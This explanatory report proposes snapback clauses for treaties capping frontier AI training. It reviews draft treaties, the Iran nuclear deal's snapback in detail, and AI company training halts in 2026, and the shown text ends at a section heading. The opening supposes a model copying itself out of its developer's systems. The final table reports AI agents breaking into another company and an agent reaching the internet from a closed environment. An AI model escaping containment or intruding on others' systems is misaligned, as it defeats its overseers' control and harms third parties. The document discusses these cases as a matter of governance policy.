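# Snapback provisions to reimpose AI training limits after resumption

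## What a snapback clause is and where AI proposals stand

A snapback provision restores a lifted restriction through a procedure agreed in advance, without renegotiation. The best-known example is in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which allowed lifted United Nations sanctions to return. A treaty limiting AI training could include the same kind of provision.

Researchers have drafted several agreements under which governments would halt frontier training, meaning the training of AI models at least as capable as the best yet built. Most of the drafts expect the halt to end one day, because a permanent one would forgo the benefits of the technology. Suppose that governments lift the halt, companies resume training, and some months later testers find that a new model can copy itself out of its developer's systems. Several governments want to reimpose the halt, but if the agreement has no snapback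 clause, they must negotiate with rivals again while training continues. The country whose company built the model now has a lead to protect and a reason to dispute the finding. A snapback clause settles the terms for reimposing the halt earlier, when every party still wants the first agreement and none knows whose model will prompt a new halt.

### Withdrawal, sunset, escape clause and suspension

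Treaties contain several provisions that release a state from a limit, and these are easily confused with a snapback. They loosen the limit for one party or for all, whereas a snapback tightens it.

A state can end its treaty obligations by withdrawing. The United States did this in 2002, when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union on missile defences. The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave if "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*).

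Under a sunset clause, the limits lapse on a fixed date unless the parties extend them. New START, the last treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term. The two countries extended it once, by five years, and it has now expired.

An escape clause lets a party temporarily suspend an obligation without leaving the treaty if it suffers a defined kind of harm. The standard example is Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the 1947 trade treaty, which lets a government raise a tariff again when a surge of imports seriously injures a domestic industry. The clause frees that government from its obligation to keep the tariff low, so it is not a snapback, even though an old tariff returns. An escape clause in an AI treaty would let one state train above the limit.

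Suspension means that a party stops carrying out its obligations without leaving the treaty. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, alleging that the United States was not complying.

Under these four devices, a government alarmed by a new AI model can only threaten to stop observing the limits too, which does not help if it wants everyone to observe them again.

### FLOP, compute caps and relaxation

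Most AI proposals limit the size of training runs, which is measured by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used. A FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. A compute cap is an agreed upper limit on the FLOP used to train a model.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that argues for a halt, has a draft treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Article II* of the treaty defines an H100-equivalent as the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, which performs 990 trillion operations a second in a common number format. At that speed, one chip would need about 320 years to perform 10^25 operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need 28 hours for 10^25 and 117 days for 10^27. Real training runs reach perhaps half of a chip's top speed, so these times roughly double in practice.

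Drafters favour compute limits because they can check them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI chips are expensive and specialised, and that frontier development takes thousands of them. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge a model's capabilities. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists several other ways to set the limit: freezing each company at its present level, letting laggards catch up with the leader but not pass it, banning a defined dangerous capability, or limiting the number of chips each entity may hold. The post considers all of these suboptimal, including compute caps, and proposes setting the threshold by how long a skilled team would need to break out of the pause.

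A compute cap weakens over time because developers keep finding better algorithms and data, which let them train more capable models with the same amount of compute. Scher and colleagues accept this and propose restricting research as well. Finke says that a compute cap alone would not pause AI development, even if it were set below the amounts developers commonly use. So unless the parties have also limited research, a snapback that restores a cap of 10^25 after three years will permit stronger models than the cap did before.

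A relaxation is the agreed raising or lifting of a cap or halt. Finke, a researcher at ETH Zurich, describes it as a series of gradual increases in the cap, each taking effect once the parties have met a "relaxation condition". A "termination condition", which ends the agreement for good, is a special case of this, because a high enough cap is equivalent to no cap.

### The example agreement

A hypothetical treaty makes the choices concrete. No government has proposed it, and its numbers are round figures chosen for illustration. It has seven parties, among them the United States and China, and it moves through these stages:

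1. The halt. No party permits anyone on its territory to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Smaller runs continue.
2. The first relaxation. The parties raise the cap a hundredfold, to 10^27 FLOP per model.
3. The snapback. If a defined problem appears, the cap falls back to 10^25, and no state has to sign anything new.

Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. The halt in the example would still allow training runs about twice that large.

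Without the third stage, parties that had raised the cap to 10^27 and wanted to lower it again after something went wrong would have to amend the treaty. Under the general law of treaties, an amendment binds only the states that accept it. If one party refused, it would stay at 10^27 while the other six bound themselves to a hundredth of that. Few governments would sign on those terms, so each party would in effect hold a veto. Meanwhile, a developer with 100,000 H100-equivalents could finish a run at the raised cap within four to eight months of the relaxation, which is little time for seven governments to negotiate.

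The third stage can work only if the parties have settled several points beforehand. They need a trigger, which is the event or measurement that starts the return of the limits, and an invoking party, which is the state, official or body entitled to start the procedure. They also need a rule for settling disagreements, such as a reversed default, under which the limits return unless a vote stops them. The clause must also name the level to which the limits return, here 10^25.

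### What existing proposals provide

Finke's paper is the most direct treatment of how an AI halt would end. The mechanism for weakening or ending such an agreement, Finke writes, has received little attention, because early work concentrated on the restrictions themselves, and some people see the lack of consensus on this point as an obstacle to any agreement. To look for models, the paper surveys eight treaties or pairs of treaties:

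- the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, with its successors
- the Washington Naval Treaty
- the Non-Proliferation Treaty
- the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright
- the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty
- the 1972 convention against biological weapons
- the Paris Agreement on climate change
- the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, together with its Montreal Protocol

None of them sets specific criteria for ending the treaty entirely. Their exit clauses mostly cover a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

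The closest example of a returning limit in this material is the American record under the Paris Agreement. The United States withdrew, rejoined soon afterwards, and gave notice of withdrawal again four years later. The commitment returned only because one administration chose to restore it, and a later administration was free to drop it.

Finke then grades seven ways of deciding when to relax a cap, including a fixed time limit, the absence of AI-related incidents, and progress in preparedness (both safety research and society's resilience). The criteria include accuracy, meaning whether the condition captures that the danger has really passed, and verifiability, meaning whether everyone can tell when the parties have met it. No option scores high on both. Progress in preparedness is the only one with high accuracy, and its verifiability is medium. A fixed time limit is easy to verify but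 inaccurate. These grades are a good argument for a return clause, though Finke does not draw that conclusion. If every available test for lifting a cap is either hard to check or likely to be wrong, the parties will sometimes lift it too early and need a way to correct the mistake.

The paper's own recommendation includes no such correction. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which Finke bases on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. The paper comes closest to reimposing limits when it discusses a single global AI project, which would have to work out when to start and stop further restrictions.

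MIRI's draft treaty gives more power to a standing body, an international agency called the ISIA. Under Article IV, states ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to the agency in advance. If monitoring of a reported run reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour, the agency can order a pause of that run, or of a whole class of runs, until it judges that they can safely proceed. A state that discovers a run above the cap must halt it and may resume it only with the agency's approval.

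The power to pause has much in common with a snapback. It needs no new treaty or vote of the parties, and it could cover a broad "class" of runs. But the agency uses it to stop particular projects under an unchanged cap, not to restore a limit that the parties had lifted. The draft also provides ways to change the cap. The treaty's Technical Secretariat may modify the thresholds, and the Executive Council may, by a two-thirds majority, authorise exceptions, including for runs above 10^24. Article IV has no rule for withdrawing such an exception.

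A general power to change the numbers is similar to a snapback because it is also a procedure agreed in advance, and the secretariat could use it to lower a cap that it had earlier raised. But a snapback fixes the new figure and the trigger beforehand. With a general power, officials must still choose whether to act, when, and what the new figure should be, and the states with most to lose can lobby them on each choice. The draft's rule on silence is also the opposite of a reversed default, because a reported run is approved if, after 30 days, the agency has neither replied nor extended its review.

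The MIRI treaty is designed to make withdrawal unattractive. Article XV of *If Anyone Builds It* makes the treaty's duration unlimited and lets a state leave for extraordinary events with 12 months' notice. During that time, the state must hand over or disable its chip-making equipment and every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which Scher and colleagues estimate cost about 500,000 dollars. Afterwards, the remaining members may still take "Protective Actions" against it if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. Drafters have less use for a snapback if they intend a cap to last indefinitely and be hard to leave. But Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, say their version would last until development can proceed safely, and they allow its thresholds to change after it takes effect. If a threshold is raised, members would face the question of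 how to lower it again.

Other proposals contain parts of the mechanism. *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, outlines a treaty under which models above a compute threshold would need strict oversight, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. As in the MIRI draft, a body could stop work, but there would be no earlier limit for it to restore. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, by Andrea Miotti and a co-author, would simply ban the development of AI systems above the cap.

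Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, comes closest to the sequence in the example agreement. As Gan (2026) describes it in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart it in 2040. During the pause, inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Gan's summary ends with the restart.

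Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause of this kind as held together by a threat that is close to the opposite of a snapback. Each country watches for secret progress by the other, and restarts its own development if it finds some in time and recovering its position is worth the cost and the added risk. Fear of that response deters cheating, but only if there is enough time to respond, and that time shrinks because installed compute keeps growing during the pause. In Gan's illustrative calibration, where compute doubles every six months, the weaker country would need 12 months to catch up with a halted leader at the start of the pause and only 5.74 months two years later. Voluntary cooperation becomes unsustainable after month 18.9.

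That remedy suits a breach by a rival. A snapback is for cases where the bad news is about the technology and nobody has cheated. The remedy does nothing in those cases, because the parties would want everyone to stop. Gan's clock still applies, though, because a second pause would, other things being equal, begin with more chips installed than the first, leaving less time to answer a secret advance.

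A snapback also requires the capacity to enforce the restored limits. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines governments' capacity to impose restrictions if they come to see further development as an unacceptable risk. The regime it considers would track chip production, monitor hardware and restrict research that undermines the threshold, all under international verification. If the parties to the example agreement dismantled such monitoring when they raised the cap to 10^27, they could still invoke the snapback but would have no way to tell whether anyone had obeyed it.

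As of early December 2026, no known proposal for AI training limits had a full snapback clause, meaning one that specifies what triggers it, who can invoke it and what level the limits return to. One may have gone unnoticed, since several of the drafts are long treaty texts with annexes.

### No international cap in force

A snapback clause would currently have no limits to restore, because as of early December 2026 no international agreement caps the training of AI models. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk and places extra duties on its developer, but it allows such training. The pauses in training at AI companies during 2026 were the companies' own decisions.

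*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in late September that the two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's term for AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' statements, which nearly match. Under both, the two sides will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that, before a further summit in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control, and alerting each other to serious incidents. Such a channel could one day carry the news that triggers a snapback, but neither government has committed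 to doing anything in response.

The summit, held in Shenzhen on 19 November, covered trade and drug controls as well as AI. In a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says the two presidents agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions without a human involved. He also said that American companies must keep their lead. In the same week, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

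Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency for 2027, has the broader plan, a "Manchester Compact" on AI that Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for on 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists the guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and the technology serves good ends and stays out of the wrong hands. None of these limits training. *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي*, in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, says that the plan does not aim to stop AI development and that the compact is so far a British proposal with no binding force.

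Its prospects depend on the United States and China, which any training cap would also need. Krasodomski (2026), of the London think tank Chatham House, argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain must have both on board. President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, as the Associated Press recalls in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), and Britain hopes for signatures only at the Manchester summit in November 2027. According to Politico reporting relayed by the Greek site enikos.gr in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, Burnham is expected to avoid any substantive move in Miami and to start private talks there instead.

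## The Iran nuclear deal's snapback, 2015 to 2026

Governments have started the snapback process in the Iran nuclear deal three times, twice in 2020 and once in 2025. They still disagree about whether the 2025 attempt brought the sanctions back.

Iran concluded the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), in Vienna in July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, at a purity of no more than 3.67 per cent. That purity is enough for a power station but far below the roughly 90 per cent that a weapon needs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, would carry out inspections. In return, the other participants would lift their own sanctions and those of the UN Security Council.

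A substantive decision by the 15-member Council needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the UK and the US). Without the snapback clause, reimposing sanctions after lifting them would have taken a new resolution, and the clause prevented Russia or China from using a veto to block their return.

### How the clause works

The snapback clause is spread over two documents. Paragraphs 36 and 37 of the deal set out a procedure for disputes. UN Security Council *Resolution 2231* (2015) endorses the deal, reproduces it as an annex and, in paragraphs 7 to 15, contains the part that binds all UN members. Under paragraph 7, seven earlier resolutions on Iran, which contained the sanctions, would end once the IAEA reported that Iran had taken a list of first steps. The agency reported this in January 2016.

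A participant that believes the other side is breaking the deal can take these steps:

1. It refers the issue to the Joint Commission, on which all the participants sit. The commission has 15 days to resolve it.
2. If that fails, any participant can refer the issue to the foreign ministers, who have another 15 days. Alongside this or instead of it, either side can ask for an Advisory Board of three people, one from each side and one independent. The board gives a non-binding opinion within 15 days.
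3. The Joint Commission has up to five more days to consider the board's opinion.
4. If the complaining participant is still dissatisfied, and considers the issue to be "significant non-performance", it can stop carrying out its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or do both.

These stages take at most 35 days unless the participants extend them. The commission and the ministers can each do so by consensus, and the deal does not limit the number or length of extensions, as Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The dispute resolution mechanism that could lead to the snap back* (2020) pointed out. The post described the duty to act in good faith as the check on abuse. The complainant must consent to any extension, but if it agrees to an open-ended one, the deal sets no date for the next stage to begin.

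The notification starts a 30-day clock. Under paragraph 11 of the UN Security Council resolution, it must come from a "JCPOA participant State" and concern an issue that this state "believes constitutes significant non-performance". Neither the resolution nor the JCPOA defines "significant non-performance", and one state can start the clock without an inspector or court confirming its complaint.

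Within those 30 days the Council must vote on a draft resolution to *continue* the sanctions relief. If no member has submitted a draft within ten days, the Council's president must do so. If the Council does not adopt the resolution, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day, unless the Council decides otherwise. Supporters of relief must therefore find nine votes and avoid a veto, so France, the UK or the US can each restore the sanctions alone by voting against the resolution. A Russian or Chinese veto would also restore them.

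After snapback, six of the seven old resolutions apply "in the same manner" as before 2015. The clause omits the seventh, which had only extended the term of a panel of experts. A few exemptions remain, including those for supplies used to rebuild the Arak reactor to a safer design and to ship surplus enriched uranium abroad.

The notifying state can stop the 30-day countdown by telling the Council, before it ends, that the participants have resolved the issue. No other state can do this. The text contains no procedure for pausing the countdown during talks, so a pause would require a new Council decision.

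Under paragraph 14, the restored sanctions do not apply retroactively to contracts that companies had already signed with Iran, provided that the work is consistent with the deal, the new resolution and "the previous resolutions". A contract for something the old sanctions prohibited fails that test, so the clause protects completed business better than unfinished business. Paragraph 15 rules out penalties for trade that was lawful when it took place, and encourages governments to consult each other about unintended harm.

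Both documents also record Iran's statement that if the sanctions return in whole or in part, it will treat this as grounds to stop performing its commitments. Invoking the clause would therefore risk the nuclear limits that the threat of sanctions protected.

Under paragraph 8, all provisions of the resolution would lapse on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's Adoption Day, and the Council would close the Iranian nuclear file. Paragraph 9 made an exception if the old sanctions had returned by then. A notification therefore had to reach the Council by mid-September 2025 for its 30 days to run out in time. A government that wanted to go through all 35 days of the dispute stages first had to start by mid-August.

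### The two attempts of 2020

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions. From mid-2019 Iran exceeded the deal's limits, one after another. On 14 January 2020 Britain, France and Germany referred the breaches to the Joint Commission, the first of the stages above. On 23 January they agreed to extend the discussion, and on 4 February they agreed to extend it indefinitely, according to a chart in Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*. They did not go on to notify the Security Council. The three governments wanted to keep Iran in the deal, and Iran's foreign minister had said that Iran would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty if they went to the Council.

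Seven months later the United States tried to invoke the clause. A UN ban on arms sales to Iran was about to lapse, and in mid-August the Council had rejected an American draft to extend it. Only the Dominican Republic voted with the US. On 20 August the US notified the Council of significant non-performance by Iran.

The dispute was over whether the United States still had the right to invoke snapback. Its lawyers argued that it did, because paragraph 10 of the UN Security Council resolution names the United States among the "JCPOA participants" and the resolution has no procedure for removing a state from that list. On this reading, leaving the deal did not remove a right that the Council had granted. Opponents replied that a participant is a state that participates, and that the White House had titled its own 2018 memorandum "Ceasing U.S. Participation". Russia cited a 1971 opinion of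 the International Court of Justice that a party which disowns its obligations cannot keep the rights that come with them.

Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members, including Britain, France and Germany, objected to the United States' attempt to trigger snapback. Indonesia, which held the presidency, said it could take no further action because members disagreed, and Niger took the same position in September 2020. Neither submitted the draft resolution that the ten-day rule calls for. After 30 days the United States announced that the sanctions had returned because the Council had not voted to continue the relief. Almost no other government acted on the announcement, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

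As written, the snapback clause requires no one's agreement. It had no effect in 2020 because the states responsible for the next step did not accept that the notification was valid, and the text does not say who decides whether it is.

### The European notification of August 2025

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for safety, and the following month Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Moscow, Tehran, Beijing name condition for IAEA operations resumption in Iran*. The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that, by the agency's figures, Iran then held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade.

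Britain, France and Germany notified the Council on 28 August, 51 days before the resolution was due to lapse. If they had waited until autumn, they would have lost the clause, and Russia was to take over the Council's presidency in October. They also offered to support a delay of up to six months if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

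In early September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on practical arrangements for renewed inspections. France's ambassador told the Council that the three European foreign ministers had met their Iranian counterpart twice during the 30 days, according to Daily Sabah's *UN Security Council keeps Iran sanctions, leaves room for delay*. The Europeans decided that this was not enough, and the Council voted on 19 September.

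South Korea, which held the Security Council presidency, submitted the draft that would have continued the relief. Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted for it, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). France, the UK and the US were among the nine, but no veto was needed because the draft was five votes short of passing. According to the United Nations record of the meeting, the French ambassador said that the procedure had to continue but that "our hand remains outstretched" for a negotiated solution. The American representative said that a return of sanctions did not rule out lifting them later.

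Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025) describes the draft that Russia and China then proposed, which would have extended both the deal and the resolution until 18 April 2026. This would have delayed the return of sanctions by the six months that the Europeans had offered, but without their conditions. According to the United Nations record, Pakistan told the Council on 26 September that "buying more time" was essential and that a technical extension was the only logical step. The same four states voted for the draft, the same nine voted against it, and the same two abstained (United Nations, 2025). Because an extension required an ordinary resolution, the states that wanted more time again needed nine votes.

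The sanctions were due to return at 8 p.m. New York time on Saturday 27 September, or midnight GMT (Reuters, *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails*, 2025). Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the United States had betrayed diplomacy and the three European governments had "buried it" (UNifeed, *UN / IRAN SANCTIONS VOTE*, 2025).

### Who recognises the restored sanctions

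The UN measures freeze Iranian assets abroad, halt arms deals with Iran and penalise its missile programme. Within days the European Union and Britain also reinstated their own sanctions lifted under the deal, including the EU's ban on Iranian crude oil. Japan and Turkey froze Iranian assets, while Russia and China declared that the UN measures had not come back into force.

One of their objections, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) put it, is that a snapback can begin only if the 35-day procedure has failed, and the Europeans bypassed it. Under paragraph 37 of the deal, a notification includes a description of the state's good-faith efforts "to exhaust the dispute resolution process". Paragraph 11 of the resolution contains no such condition, and in paragraph 10 the Council merely encourages participants to use the procedure. The resolution should carry more weight, since the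 UN Charter obliges members to carry out the Council's decisions, whereas the deal is a political commitment. The Europeans could also point to the dispute they opened in January 2020. Whether that counts depends on whether one side can end an indefinite extension, which the text does not address.

At a Council meeting in March 2026, Russia's representative also argued that the United States, Britain, France and Germany had, through chronic violations, "stripped themselves of the right" to invoke the clause, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*. France's delegate replied that his country had never violated its obligations. The objection is weaker against the Europeans than it was against the United States in 2020, because the Europeans had stayed in the deal, although in 2023 they kept some sanctions that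 its timetable required them to lift, citing Iran's own breaches.

The remaining objection is that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council's consideration of the matter ended with it. The Russian and Chinese representatives both hold this view, according to the Iranian agency Mehr News' *Russia, China veto US resolution about Iran sanctions*. It adds nothing to the other two objections, because paragraph 9 prevented the lapse if the notification was valid, and everything ended on schedule if it was void. No court has ruled on any of these objections.

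The return of the sanctions also revived a Council committee to oversee them, named after Resolution 1737 of 2006, and a panel of experts to investigate violations, but neither has functioned. Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* reports that by September 2026 the committee had not met in the year since its revival. It has no chair because Council members could not agree on how to divide the chairs of their subsidiary bodies. The dispute has also held up the other committees, and in March Pakistan's delegate suggested settling the Iran committee separately. China and Russia rejected all eight experts the UN Secretariat proposed for the panel, according to diplomats cited in The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026).

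The panel's mandate ran for one year. On 17 September 2026 the Council voted on an American draft to renew it, and Russia and China vetoed the draft. Britain's ambassador said that the sanctions themselves remained "fully in force". The votes on the clause and its aftermath show how much depends on the rule that applies:

| Date | Proposal | For, against, abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Continue the sanctions relief | 4, 9, 2 | Failed, so the sanctions were to return |
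| 26 September 2025 | Extend the deal and resolution by six months | 4, 9, 2 | Failed |
| March 2026 | Hold a meeting on Iran despite the objections | 11, 2, 2 | Passed, because no member can veto a procedural vote |
| 17 September 2026 | Renew the expert panel for a year | 11, 2, 2 | Failed, because Russia and China could veto it |

The 2015 snapback rule restored the sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, but the panel that monitored them needed an ordinary resolution to be re-established. Under the rule used for the sanctions, the panel would easily have been restored. Russia had already ended UN monitoring of the sanctions on North Korea in the same way in March 2024, by vetoing the renewal of that panel's mandate.

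Western governments have looked for a substitute. France's ambassador said his government would study how to enforce the sanctions, and The Siasat Daily mentions one possibility, a monitoring team of willing states like the one formed after the North Korean veto. By 1 October the United States was seeking a new multilateral monitoring body (Massoud 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*). Such a team can publish evidence, but it cannot require states that reject the sanctions to cooperate.

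### Inspections and Iran's response

As it had said it would, Iran declared itself free of the deal's limits in October 2025 and declared the Cairo arrangements void in November, after the IAEA's board passed a critical resolution. The United States has been at war with Iran since early 2026. In June the two countries announced a memorandum of understanding, and the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Italy said they were ready to lift sanctions in return for clear, verifiable nuclear steps, according to IANS's *France, UK, Germany, Italy welcome US-Iran deal; signal readiness to lift sanctions* (2026). Renewed fighting undermined the memorandum soon after it took effect, as China's deputy ambassador told the Council in September.

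IAEA inspectors have still not returned to the bombed sites. The four Western governments said in a joint statement, quoted in Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, that the agency's only on-site checks since February 2026 have been at the Bushehr power station. The agency has been unable to track the highly enriched uranium stockpile for about 18 months. France's ambassador put the stockpile at more than 440 kilograms, enough for about ten nuclear devices. In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to refer Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years.

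The two sides give different reasons for the standoff. The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* (2026) quotes the Western governments as saying that no technical obstacle keeps the inspectors out. Iran blames the American and Israeli attacks. With Russia and China, it told the board in November that inspections could resume fully only after hostilities and threats end and Iran has guarantees against new strikes. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said that month that Iran's position had changed. According to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), Iran's concerns in Cairo had been practical, such as safety and contamination at the damaged sites, but Iran now says that inspectors cannot return without a wider political agreement.

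### Whether the clause worked

As a legal device, the clause did most of what its drafters wanted. Three governments took 30 days to restore sanctions that a decade of diplomacy had lifted, despite the opposition of two permanent members. They did not have to prove their case to a court or negotiate a new text. The rule on expiry also worked, at least for the states that recognise the notification. For them, the sanctions outlived the resolution's end date because the snapback took effect 21 days earlier. The European leaders' offer of June 2026 suggests that the restored sanctions had some value in bargaining, since without them the leaders would have had nothing to offer.

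The case against the snapback is that it did not achieve the sanctions' purpose, which was to keep Iran's enrichment limited and open to inspection. A year after the sanctions returned, there were fewer inspections than before and no limits that Iran accepted. The bombing and Iran's law suspending cooperation both came before the notification, so the clause did not cause the first loss of access. But the return of sanctions gave Iran its stated reason to stop cooperating, which reduced any chance that the Cairo arrangements, less than three weeks old when the 30 days ran out, would grow into regular inspections.

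The restored sanctions also apply unevenly. The UN measures on weapons and missile technology matter most when they involve arms producers such as Russia and China, which are both permanent members of the Security Council. At the September 2026 vote, Britain accused Russia of receiving Iranian-designed drones for its war in Ukraine, and the United States said the panel would have provided information on prohibited defence cooperation. Without a committee or panel, the Council has no agreed way to establish whether such accusations are true.

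The strongest objection to the snapback clause is that it was a remedy only for Iranian breaches. When the United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions, Iran had no comparable remedy, because invoking the clause would have restored sanctions on Iran itself. Iran could only stop meeting its own commitments, which it began to do in 2019, and others then cited those breaches as grounds for invoking the clause.

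On balance, the clause's voting rule succeeded in restoring the sanctions for most of the states that already wanted them. But their return did little to change the conduct of Russia or China, or to bring back the Iranian behaviour they were meant to secure.

### What an AI agreement could borrow

Several parts of the snapback clause would suit the example agreement, whose cap was raised from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP. The simplest is the reuse of existing rules. Nobody had to draft new sanctions in 2025, because the clause listed six earlier resolutions by number and restored them unchanged. The AI agreement could likewise keep the 10^25 cap, its definitions and its inspection rules in a dormant annex.

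The reversed default would also suit an AI agreement, because a party that wants training to continue at 10^27 would have to win a vote, and a party that benefits from delay would gain nothing by blocking one. The fixed clock is worth copying too, but the open-ended extension is not, because it left the European complaint of January 2020 suspended for more than five years. At their shortest, the Iran deal's dispute stages and 30-day clock total 65 days, between a quarter and half of the four to eight months that a large developer would need for a run at the raised cap.

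The snapback's failures are also useful to drafters of an AI agreement. The American attempt in 2020 failed over who counted as a participant, so the agreement should specify whether a party that has withdrawn, or has itself broken the cap, can still invoke the snapback. Someone other than the parties should have the authority to declare that the limits are back in force. The inspectors' mandate should return and renew by default, as the cap does, unlike that of the UN's expert panel. The power to invoke the snapback should not expire on a date unrelated to the danger. The Europeans had to act in August 2025 partly because they would otherwise have lost the option in October.

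In paragraph 27 of its resolution, the UN Security Council decided that the Iran deal's provisions set no precedent for any other state or for the principles of international law. AI negotiators could copy the design, but they could not cite it as an accepted rule.

The Iran snapback restored sanctions on a single state. Britain, France and Germany gave up some trade by invoking it, but they did not have to close a reactor or limit a programme of their own. In the example agreement, by contrast, a government that invokes the snapback also lowers the cap to 10^25 for its own companies, so the United States would have to stop American training runs in order to stop Chinese ones. This makes a frivolous or purely hostile notification less likely, but it also makes a justified one less likely, especially from the country whose developers are ahead. A government whose companies are behind might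 invoke the clause just to hold back the leader.

A refusal to recognise the restored limits would also do more damage under an AI agreement than it did in Iran's case. When Russia and China rejected the restored sanctions on Iran, the sanctions lost some of their effect, but the states that applied them took on no new danger by complying. If China or the United States rejected the return of the AI cap and went on training at 10^27 FLOP, the parties that obeyed would fall behind a rival, much as they would if one party refused an amendment. A single refusal by a leading AI power could therefore end the restored limit for everyone.

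## Halts, restarts and second halts at AI companies in 2026

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, halted part of its frontier training over the summer of 2026, restarted its largest run on 28 August and began a wider, 11-day halt on 20 September. This is the closest real case of limits returning after frontier training resumed, but it was not a snapback because nobody had written the terms of the second halt beforehand. No government has yet lifted a limit on frontier training and then reimposed it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, later postponed a training run as a precaution.

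Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text and other data. OpenAI halted reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage in which a model attempts tasks, often by running code and using tools, and a scoring system rewards success. Neither company limited the FLOP used in a run, as the example agreement would. Each decided alone when to stop and restart.

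| Halt | Dates (2026) | Scope | Trigger | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer halt | Two weeks, announced 18 August | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Its agents' break-in at another company, and signs that a new model might be dangerous in cyberattacks | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI, largest RL run | On hold until 28 August | One planned run | The same | New safety and security requirements in place |
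| OpenAI, September halt | 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | An agent reached the internet from a closed environment | Gap closed, and further attack tests done |
| Anthropic, delay | November to January at least | Pretraining of its next model | No incident; a higher safety standard | Anthropic satisfied with its progress |

### OpenAI's summer halt

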